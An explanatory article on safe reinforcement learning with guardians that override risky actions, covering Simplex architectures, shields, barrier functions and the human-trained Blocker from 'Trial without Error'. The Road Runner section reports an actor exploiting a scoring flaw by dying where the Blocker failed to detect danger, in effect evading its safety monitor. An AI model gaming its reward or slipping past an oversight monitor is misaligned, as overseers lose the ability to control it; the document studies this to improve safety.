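# Safe reinforcement learning with a guardian that overrides risky actions: from robots to treatment recommendation

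## What is an actor with a guardian?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that earn more reward. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment. Some of the actions the program tries may do harm, and the field of safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. One approach uses two components. The *actor* is the learned part, which proposes actions in pursuit of its task. The *guardian* is separate and checks each proposed action before it takes effect, and can block, correct or replace it.

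Engineers also call the guardian a safety filter, a blocker or a shield, but these names correspond only loosely to differences in design. "Shield" has the narrowest meaning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses it for a guardian computed from a formal specification of forbidden behaviour and a model of the environment, though other writers use it more broadly.

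### Learning to drive by trial and error

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car to drive through traffic to a destination. Most of the vocabulary here comes from their set-up. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the car's speed and position, the road ahead and the other vehicles. An *action* is one setting of the steering, accelerator and brake. The *reward* at each step is the distance the car moves along the road, with a bonus of 20 points on arrival. The simulator separately adds one point of *cost* whenever the car hits another vehicle, a traffic cone or a warning triangle.

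A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means adjusting it. The policy cannot simply grab the largest immediate reward, because accelerating into a bend earns progress now and loses the rest of the trip. Most algorithms therefore estimate a *value function*, the total reward to expect from a state onwards under a given policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s

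Here E is the average over everything that might happen, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected total if the car first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

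A *Markov decision process* describes this setting mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A description of the car that left out its speed would break this condition, since the same description could precede a gentle stop or a collision.

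Now suppose the car has never hit anything. Until it crashes, driving fast towards a cone brings the same reward as driving fast down an empty road, so nothing in the car's experience lowers its estimate of that action. Exploration adds to the danger, because the algorithm has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safety methods in robotics, similarly notes that programs that learn to predict failure from a yes-or-no crash signal learn only by experiencing failures. Two remedies partly solve this problem. A car controlled by a neural network may avoid other cones after hitting one, but it still has to crash first. A designer can also supply a measure of distance to the nearest obstacle so that the program learns from near misses, but this requires somebody who already knows what the car should avoid. A guardian is a way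 of bringing that knowledge in from outside.

### The three parts of a guardian

Hsu and colleagues looked across a wide range of robot safety methods, many of which had grown up in separate research communities, and found the same structure underneath. A *monitor* scores how dangerous a proposed action is. A *fallback policy* supplies a safer action. A *rule for intervening* settles, from the monitor's score, which action the machine carries out. The commonest rule is a plain switch, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write in roughly this form:

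- if Δ(s, a) > Δ_min, carry out the actor's action a;
- otherwise, carry out the fallback action for state s.

Δ(s, a) is the monitor's estimate of the safety margin, so a high number is good news, and Δ_min is the alarm threshold.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a stationary lorry, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor calculates how much room would remain if the car followed the actor's proposal for one second and then braked hard. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a similar stopping margin. The threshold in this example is 5 metres. The actor proposes to hold its speed. After one second, the car would be 40 metres from the lorry and would need 40 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate). The margin would be zero, so the fallback policy brakes instead. Continuous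 braking would stop the car 20 metres short of the lorry, though in practice the actor makes a new proposal a second later and the monitor checks again. If the actor had proposed to slow by 2 metres per second, the margin would have been 8.6 metres and the guardian would have allowed the action.

The guardian intervened when the lorry was still 60 metres away and nothing had gone wrong, which is typical. Hsu and colleagues distinguish failures from states in which failure has become unavoidable, such as when a drone is flying at an obstacle too fast to miss it. A monitor that reacts only to failures reacts too late. The guardian should instead check whether the fallback could still rescue the machine after the proposed action. If the fallback works at the start, and every action the guardian accepts leaves it still working, then the machine can always be saved, whatever the actor proposes.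 Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect.

The proof holds only if the monitor is right. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the same car needs 80 metres to stop, so the calculation above no longer holds. Robot engineers have built supervisors whose safety they can verify under stated assumptions, but a trained neural network used as a monitor provides no guarantee on its own.

Designs vary in all three parts. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the permitted actions with a fixed yes-or-no rule and moves each proposed action to the nearest permitted one instead of discarding it. The driving guardian of Peng and colleagues uses a previously trained expert driver for two of the parts. It monitors the probability that the expert would choose the actor's action, and the expert takes over driving when that probability falls below a set level. An action therefore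 counts as dangerous when the expert would be unlikely to choose it, however far the car is from a crash.

Some safeguards have a monitor but no real fallback. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) criticizes safeguards for language-model agents for this, since they usually respond to an alarm by refusing to act. If the agent is steering a car that is already speeding toward an obstacle, refusing to act causes the accident.

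The word "supervised" has two meanings in this literature. In machine learning, *supervised learning* means training on labelled examples, such as pictures tagged "cat" or "dog", or driving actions that a person has marked safe or unsafe. In control engineering, a supervisor is a system that oversees another system while it runs. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses the engineering sense when it calls the safety filter a "supervisory scheme". Every guardian supervises in that sense, including the braking guardian above, which uses a formula and no labels. A guardian that learns from a record of human vetoes also uses supervised learning, because the vetoes serve as labels.

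### Penalties, constraints and critics

The most obvious alternative to a guardian is to train the actor to maximise reward minus a penalty proportional to the harm it causes. The actor then learns to risk harm whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. If a collision loses 10 points and a risky overtaking manoeuvre gains 1 point with a 5% chance of collision, the expected penalty is half a point, so the actor learns to overtake. A designer can raise the penalty, but the actor still has to collide a few times to learn about it.

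A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps reward and cost apart. The task becomes to maximise the expected total reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the budget. No amount of reward can now buy extra cost beyond the budget. But the limit applies to an average. Leaving discounting aside, a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip permits nine clean trips and a crash. The learning algorithm may also overshoot the budget on its way to a policy that respects it. Cao and colleagues put the objection to both methods plainly: they assume that the agent learns to be safe through experience with violations. A guardian rules on one particular action, before it happens.

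A guardian is easy to confuse with the *critic* in ordinary actor-critic learning, because both score the actor's choices. The critic estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses that estimate to adjust the actor's policy. The critic cannot stop an action, and the actor can run without it after training. A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of future failure, and it becomes part of a guardian only when it is connected to a rule that can override the actor.

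Peng and colleagues compared these approaches in their simulator. They trained on 100 road scenes and tested on 50 others with the guardian removed. Two standard algorithms with a penalty in the reward had average costs of 8.7 and 3.9 per trip and completed 68% and 41% of trips, respectively. Three methods with a constraint on average cost had lower costs, between 1.0 and 2.2, but completed between 21% and 65% of trips. The actor trained under a guardian had a cost of 0.56 and completed 85% of trips, and its cost during training stayed close to zero.

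That is a large difference, but the comparison was uneven, because the guardian contained an expert driver and the penalty and constraint methods did not have one. The researchers had trained that expert with one of the constraint methods, for much longer and with the cost of a crash doubled, so it had already crashed in simulation during its own training. Imitating the same expert gave an even lower safety cost of 0.13, but the imitator finished only 57% of its trips and averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the actor that learned under the guardian. Some of the safety therefore came from access to a good driver, and the guardian seems to have contributed by producing an actor that was reasonably safe without driving very slowly.

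### Where to set the alarm

Any monitor that makes mistakes makes two kinds. A *missed danger* is a harmful action that the guardian lets through; a *false alarm* is a harmless action that it blocks. Suppose an actor proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would end in a collision, and suppose the monitor sometimes misjudges the distance to the obstacle. These illustrative counts show what happens as the designer raises the threshold:

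| Block if estimated margin is at or below | Dangers blocked | Missed dangers | False alarms | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 35 | 15 | 10 | 940 |
| 5 metres | 45 | 5 | 60 | 890 |
| 10 metres | 49 | 1 | 240 | 710 |

Raising the setting from 0 to 5 metres prevents ten collisions but adds 50 false alarms. Raising it from 5 to 10 metres prevents four more collisions but adds another 180 false alarms. Changing the setting cannot reduce both kinds of error at once; that requires a better monitor. The balance also depends on how common danger is, and it is much harder to strike when harmful actions are rare.

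False alarms can keep a robot from doing its task. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe from collisions, and recall prototype self-driving cars that settled for the motorway exit after failing to find a safe gap in moderate traffic. The right threshold for overriding an action depends on how much harm false alarms and missed dangers each cause, which a monitor's accuracy score does not measure.

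*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a small experiment that shows the trade-off. A simulated drone had to deliver a package past some buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it sideways. The shield blocked any action after which the lowest achievable risk of a crash over the next 20 steps exceeded a threshold of 0, 3% or 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The zero-risk shield made the drone take the long way round a building and reduced its final reward, while the two more tolerant shields let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than it flew with no shield. Drones with a tolerant shield also learned faster and earned more reward than drones with the strictest shield or none. Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied how much agreement the expert required. Above a fairly low level, 0.05, requiring more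 agreement made the trained driver worse, because the actor got less and less practice, until at the extreme the expert did all the driving.

### When the guardian acts

A guardian may work during training, during use, or only while an algorithm computes a policy from records, and results from one case do not apply to another. Peng and colleagues use a guardian to protect the car during training, then test whether the actor has learned enough to drive without it. Pandya and colleagues add theirs to an already trained language-model agent, so the two must be judged together; the agent itself may be no safer than before. The shields in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* can stay in place during both training and use.

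In the remaining case, the algorithm works from records of past states, actions and outcomes, so there is no live action to block. It computes which actions look best, but may give a high value to an action that the records barely cover. A guardian can restrict which actions count in this computation. Cai and colleagues use this mechanism in video games, where their guardian also screens live actions. When the algorithm computes the value of a state, it averages only over the permitted next actions, so a forbidden action cannot raise that value, however high its estimated reward. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) applies the guarded approach to medicine, where doses can't be tried out on patients. This kind of guardian acts only before the policy is put to use, so nothing checks the policy's recommendations for new patients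 unless somebody adds a second guardian at the bedside.

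## How did robot control come to pair a learner with a safety supervisor?

Engineers first paired an untrusted controller with a trusted one to make software upgrades safer, before machine learning was involved. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better way to run a process and shown that it worked on a pilot plant. The line manager rejected it because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped production. The usual protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but this doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

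Sha and colleagues therefore developed the *Simplex architecture*, which lets different programs run side by side and give different commands, as long as they all meet the same safety requirements. Sha described the idea more generally in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw wrote in a 2008 doctoral dissertation that the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

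An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the machine. When necessary, a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. The high-performance controller is the actor. The decision module and baseline controller make up the guardian, with the baseline as its fallback policy.

The baseline has to take over while it can still keep the machine safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues define the *recoverable region* R as the states from which the baseline can do this indefinitely. The decision module hands control to the baseline if the actor's next action would take the machine outside R.

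Sha (2008) explained the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. If a fast program is too complex to verify, engineers can let it rearrange a list, check that the result is in order, and use a slow but verified program if the check fails or time runs out. A command to a machine is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. But engineers only need to know that the machine will still be within the range that the simple controller can handle.

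Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. Those laws had by then been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can manage. Sha also gave the example of a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to remain safe whatever the patient presses.

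Besides a good baseline, the guarantee requires engineers to verify three things, according to Sha: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have assumed possible. Timing is still a weak point. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing designs for backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

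### A supervisor that also teaches

Simplex treats the actor as a black box and learns nothing from its mistakes. In 2004, Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, put a trusted controller next to a reinforcement learner and used it for two jobs. It supplied actions to the robot, and it supplied examples for the actor to imitate. The robot carried out a blend of the two proposals:

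a = k·a_actor + (1 − k)·a_supervisor

The number k runs from 0 (the supervisor has full control) to 1 (the actor has full control). It also splits each adjustment to the actor. A share k comes from reinforcement learning, and the remaining 1 − k pulls the actor towards the supervisor's action. In earlier designs, the critic's estimate of future reward also scaled this pull. Rosenstein and Barto objected that a critic is unreliable early in training and could then push the actor away from good advice.

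The value of k depended on a count of past visits to each part of the state space. It started at 0, rose as the arm returned to familiar positions, and slowly fell again for positions the arm seldom visited.

The task was to swing a robot arm to a target with as little effort as possible. The supervisor moved the arm straight towards the target, which worked from the first trial but wasted effort. On a simulated arm, the supervisor alone used 258 units of effort, while two examples after 5,000 trials of learning used 228 and 229. On a real arm with seven joints, effort fell by about 20% in 120 trials, but the average movement took slightly longer, 4.34 seconds instead of 4.16. Performance got worse for the first 10 to 20 trials because the untrained actor's commands were to stay still, and blending them with the supervisor's commands left the arm moving slowly against gravity.

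This is a guardian only in a loose sense, because k measures how familiar a state is, not how dangerous it is. Nothing checks the blended action either. If the actor steers left around an obstacle and the supervisor steers right, the average goes straight into it. The method does show that a trusted controller can make trial-and-error learning practical on a real robot, and that the learner can outperform the supervisor.

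### Where is the point of no return?

Simplex needs a boundary between states from which rescue is possible and states from which it is not. Control theorists have several ways to calculate one. Take again a car approaching a stationary lorry, at distance d and speed v, with a maximum braking rate b. Its *safe set* contains every state from which some choice of actions avoids a crash:

S = { (d, v) : d ≥ v² / 2b }

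At 20 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared, the boundary is 40 metres from the lorry. The recoverable region of a particular fallback may be smaller. A cautious fallback that brakes at only 3 metres per second squared needs about 67 metres, so the guardian must intervene much earlier and produces more false alarms.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the safe set for machines too complicated for such a simple formula, and it allows for disturbances such as wind or a slippery road. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to stay safe and the disturbance does its worst. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from failure in state s, negative once failure has happened. In discrete time steps, the worst-case margin V satisfies:

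V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }

Here w is the disturbance, and f gives the next state. V(s) is the smaller of the state's present margin and the best margin the controller can guarantee from the next step onwards. The state is safe if V(s) is at least zero. If the road might reduce the car's braking rate to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs up to 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At 45 metres from the lorry, it would have 5 metres to spare on a good road, but its worst-case margin is −5 metres, so the guardian should have kept it from getting that close.

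In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry applied game theory to machines that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. Their safety guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right and that real disturbances stay within the stated limits. It also takes a lot of computation, which grows rapidly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values each for distance and speed has 10,000 cells, but a robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so a grid with 100 values for each would need 10²⁴ cells.

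A *control barrier function* avoids computing the whole game, provided that somebody can find a suitable function h that is zero at the boundary and positive inside. The guardian then allows only actions that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as the car gets closer to the boundary, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. For the car, h is the spare stopping distance, d − v²/2b. Working through the algebra gives an upper limit on acceleration of b(αh/v − 1). With the car at 20 metres per second, b at 5 and α at 0.5 per second, the limits are:

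| Distance to lorry | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 60 metres | 2.5 |
| 80 metres | 40 metres | 0 |
| 60 metres | 20 metres | −2.5 |
| 40 metres | 0 metres | −5 |

The car may still speed up at 100 metres, but it has to brake gently at 60 and fully at 40. A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. A guardian with a barrier function can instead make the smallest change that brings the actor's proposal within the limit.

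The whole table depends on b. On the wet road described earlier, the car needs 80 metres to stop, but the guardian would still let it hold its speed at that distance. A moment later no action could prevent the crash, and nothing in the calculation would show this.

A closely related tool, the *barrier certificate*, is a proof about one particular controller. Yang, Islam and colleagues used barrier certificates to identify the recoverable region of a Simplex baseline. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents an automated way to derive the switching rule from the certificate.

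### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety rules concern the order of events, which a distance cannot express. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a valve that, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Computer scientists write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", and one step per second, the valve rule is:

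G( opens → (X open ∧ XX open ∧ XXX open) )

A program can translate this formula into an *automaton*, a machine that tracks how far the sequence has got and whether it has broken the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues combined the automaton with a simplified model of the environment and treated the result as a game between the system and its environment.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a drone on a grid to show how to solve the game by working backwards. The algorithm starts a list of unsafe squares with those that contain a building. It then adds any square from which the wind could push the drone into a listed square, whatever the drone does. One empty square next to a building is added because the wind can cause a crash whether the drone heads north or east. The algorithm repeats this step until no more squares qualify. The remaining squares are safe, and the shield permits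 any action that is certain to lead to another safe square.

The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield (or pre-shield) gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. This leaves the final decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm has to be able to restrict its choices to that list. A *post-posed* shield (or post-shield) replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. This works with almost any learner, though the learner can wrongly credit the reward to the action it chose instead of the one that was carried out.

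In both cases the guarantee covers training as well as use, and it holds however badly the actor behaves. It requires a model that includes everything the real environment might do. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, and it can overstate the danger. If it overstates the danger too much, no action counts as safe and no shield exists.

Using probabilities avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a drone's chance of crashing over four steps must not exceed 10%, and one tempting action carries an 8% risk each time. At every step, the shield checks whether the risk from that point on can be kept within the limit. It always can, because the drone could take the tempting action now and avoid it afterwards. A drone that takes it four times has a 28% chance of crashing, even though the shield approved each step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement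 Learning* describes this as a clear downside of the usual design. Shields that track past risks avoid the problem, but they are harder to compute and tend to be more restrictive.

### Retraining the actor while the fallback is in charge

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller never returns control once it has taken over. This keeps the machine safe, but the machine may never finish its task. Handing control back to an unchanged actor would risk the same mistake, so Phan and colleagues retrain the actor first.

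While the baseline runs the machine, the actor continues to propose actions in shadow mode. A simulation works out where each proposal would have led. The actor receives a large penalty if the machine would have left the recoverable region, and the ordinary reward otherwise. This lets the actor learn from dangerous actions that the machine never carried out. The decision module returns control when a longer simulation shows that the retrained actor would not trigger another switch in the near future, or when the machine is far enough from the boundary. Both tests are stricter than the original switching rule, which prevents control from switching back and forth between the actor and the baseline.

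Phan and colleagues also tested whether an actor learns better from its own rejected actions or from the safe ones that replaced them. They used two algorithms to train actors to balance an inverted pendulum, for a million time steps each. They then tested every actor from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run as soon as the actor proposed an unrecoverable action. Actors that learned only from the replacements failed in every run, after about 15 of a possible 500 steps, while actors that received penalties for their rejected proposals completed every run. Replacing rejected actions with randomly chosen safe ones did not solve the problem either.

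The difference is striking, but it comes from one simple task, and the simulated driver that Peng and colleagues trained under a guardian did learn to drive tolerably without it. The experiment does show that a guardian can prevent every accident in training and the actor can still be helpless without it. Neural Simplex keeps the guardian in place, so its safety guarantee doesn't depend on the retraining, though it does depend on the prediction of the next state and on both controllers having access to the machine's full state.

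### Guardians for machines without a model

All these guardians require a model, in advance, of how the machine and its surroundings behave. That requirement is reasonable for a car's brakes but much less so for pedestrians. It also conflicts with the main attraction of reinforcement learning, which is that it works without a model. If engineers had an accurate model of everything relevant, they could often compute a good policy directly. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the missing model from data, and in some cases the guardian itself.

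*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a shield that uses an automaton inferred while the actor is running. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, deal with continuous motion instead. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives each prediction with a margin of error, and the margin is wide where there are few data. Their shield checks the actor's action in three steps:

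1. It predicts the next state if the actor has its way.
2. It predicts a fixed number of further steps under a backup controller, with a region of uncertainty around each predicted state.
3. It accepts the action if all these regions avoid danger and the last one lies inside a set of states where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely.

If the check fails, the backup acts. This happens more often when uncertainty is high, because a wide region of uncertainty is more likely to include something dangerous. To limit the risk that accumulates over time, the shield divides a total risk allowance among the steps. A 1% allowance over 1,000 steps, for example, permits a risk of one in 100,000 at each step.

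In ten simulated tasks, the shielded system had no safety violations at the end of training, although the theoretical guarantee was only that between 90% and 99% of runs would be safe. Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data for its uncertainty estimates to be accurate. The actor practised inside the learned model, where mistakes were harmless, but even after training it was unsafe on its own and still needed the shield.

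Enforcing safety sometimes reduced reward a lot. In a task where a cart had to reach a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded system scored 31 points. A method that limits only the average penalty for unsafe behavior scored 152 but violated the safety rule in 2% of cases.

The results also show how much prior knowledge the method still needs. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that someone supplies the backup controller and the set of states in which it is reliable. They tried the method on a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward, and built its backup controller from the simulator's equations. The shield then intervened at every step, so the actor contributed nothing. The guarantee held and the robot never fell. It collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright and apparently none for moving forward.

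Later in the year, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removed the need for a ready-made backup by training one alongside the actor. The backup is trained only to minimise the chance of breaking a safety rule, which designers express as an automaton. *RECREG*'s three versions need different amounts of prior knowledge. The safety guarantee holds from the first step of training if the designers know the probability of every outcome of every action. Otherwise, the system can estimate those probabilities by counting what happens, but the guarantee then begins only after it has tried every action in every state often enough.

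"Often enough" can mean a very large number of visits to each combination of state and action. The number grows with (H/ε)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ), where H is how many steps ahead the system looks, ε is the error it can tolerate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is wrong. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this is about 3.6 billion visits, up to a constant factor. The formula gives a worst case, and in small grid worlds *RECREG* nearly always reached its safety targets with far less experience. But the visits have to include dangerous actions, and the guarantee doesn't apply while the system is making those visits.

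The third version learns the probability of failure directly, without a model, so its monitor is a safety critic. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training.

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the tables of states with a neural network that predicts what will happen next. They tested this system on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The system scored higher than the other safe-learning methods tested and seldom broke the rule. The system's formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions, which nobody has proved.

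## Can a guardian learn from a human who blocks dangerous actions?

Most of the guardians described so far need somebody to define danger in advance, as a distance, a logical formula or a set of unsafe states. People can often recognise a dangerous action even if they cannot write such a definition. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to train a guardian by example. A person watched an actor play a video game and vetoed its dangerous actions, and a neural network learned to imitate the vetoes.

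Saunders and colleagues wanted the actor to learn without causing a single catastrophe. They did not formally define the word, but counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even from a beginner. For example, a car that is still learning is allowed to drive too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian.

### Training the Blocker

The human overseer sat between the actor and the game, which ran slowly enough for a person to keep up. At each step the overseer saw the state s and the proposed action a. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the actor received a penalty in place of its reward. The system stored every pair (s, a) with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action.

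After about 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained an image-recognition network, the *Blocker*, to predict the labels. The Blocker then permanently replaced the human, while the actor trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks any action that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold blocks more actions. Saunders and colleagues wanted the Blocker to miss no dangerous actions, and they accepted false alarms to achieve this. Their method was to start with a very low threshold and raise it until the actor has enough freedom to learn the game.

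The fallback was much cruder than the monitor. In Pong, the guardian replaced every blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it kept the actor's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the actor had to keep proposing actions until one was acceptable, and the Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so the actor always had a move. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a similar design by Hilleli and El-Yaniv with a more capable fallback. In their design, a classifier trained with human help detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations.

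Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers had to invent catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on Level 1. The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that the player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need skill to spot it.

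Even with such simple dangers, collecting the examples took some care. The Space Invaders actor starts on the left of the screen. Once the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and did not go near the other two for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would need about 70 hours to see enough shots at those barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the actor in the centre or on the right.

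Without oversight, actors caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on actors it had never overseen, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. That is encouraging, though the danger in Pong is very simple.

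Road Runner was harder. The Blocker cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but these agents train for many millions of frames. At the lower rate, 16 million frames would still result in 1,600 deaths.

### The top right corner of the screen

The Road Runner result came from a second attempt. Researchers already knew that actors exploit a flaw in the game's scoring. An actor that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would in Level 2 before mastering that level. The reward therefore favoured the deaths that the Blocker had to prevent.

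An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an actor with no guardian. Videos showed the actor moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker still prevented the usual version of this exploit, but the top of the screen looks different from the rest, and the Blocker's training data presumably contained no similar examples of danger.

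The actor sometimes tried actions at random, and some of them led to a death that the Blocker missed. The death earned points, so reinforcement learning made the same behaviour more common, without the actor needing any plan to deceive the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues describe the process as a random search for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A Blocker can do well on human vetoes held back from its training and still fail in this way, because those vetoes come from the first few hours of play. The actor later reaches situations that the human never saw (a distribution shift), and the reward steers it towards the Blocker's mistakes.

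To repair the Blocker, the researchers looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, though the retrained Blocker still let some deaths through. At least part of the failure therefore came from human labelling mistakes, so it is probably worth checking vetoes before training a guardian on them.

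### Why the Blocker had to stay

If the actor receives a penalty for every blocked action, it might eventually learn to behave safely without a guardian. Saunders and colleagues tested this by penalizing actors for catastrophes but no longer blocking their actions after the initial phase, in which a human had blocked the dangerous ones. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total score an actor could get, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. These actors caused far fewer catastrophes than actors with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

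To find out why, the researchers took an actor that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still proposed to enter the forbidden zone. They varied whether the actor was still learning and whether it chose actions with some randomness or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness | Yes | 0.012 |
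| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 |
| Some randomness | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 |

The actor kept attempting catastrophic actions because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old experience as it trains on new experience. An actor that avoids the forbidden zone gets no new experience of the penalty there, so its estimate drifts until it tries the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Random exploration was not the main cause, since removing it made attempts more frequent while the actor was still learning, and they became rarer only when learning stopped. Even after the actor had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

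A Blocker stops each relapse before it becomes an accident. The table covers one 2016 algorithm playing one simple game, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But a good safety record under a guardian isn't enough reason to remove the guardian while the actor is still learning.

### What the overseer's time costs

The human has to watch until the Blocker has seen enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time with a short formula:

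C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the human needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per dangerous observation, and N is the number of dangerous examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds of human time, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low only because a beginner at Pong constantly proposes catastrophic actions. After 200,000 frames the actor had learned to avoid them, and only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous. If the human had overseen an actor that already avoided them from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching, even though the network only had to learn where the bottom of the screen is.

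A safer actor therefore takes more human time to oversee, as does one that is slow to reach the danger. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, actors of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take a year or more, and concluded that their method would not scale even to other Atari games.

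The method saved labour where it worked. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a shorter version of *Trial without Error*, estimate that a human would have spent 125 hours, instead of 4, if they had watched all 5 million frames of training in Space Invaders. At their labelling rate of 40,000 frames in 4 hours, it would have taken 500 hours. The difference may arise because the actor chose an action only once every four frames.

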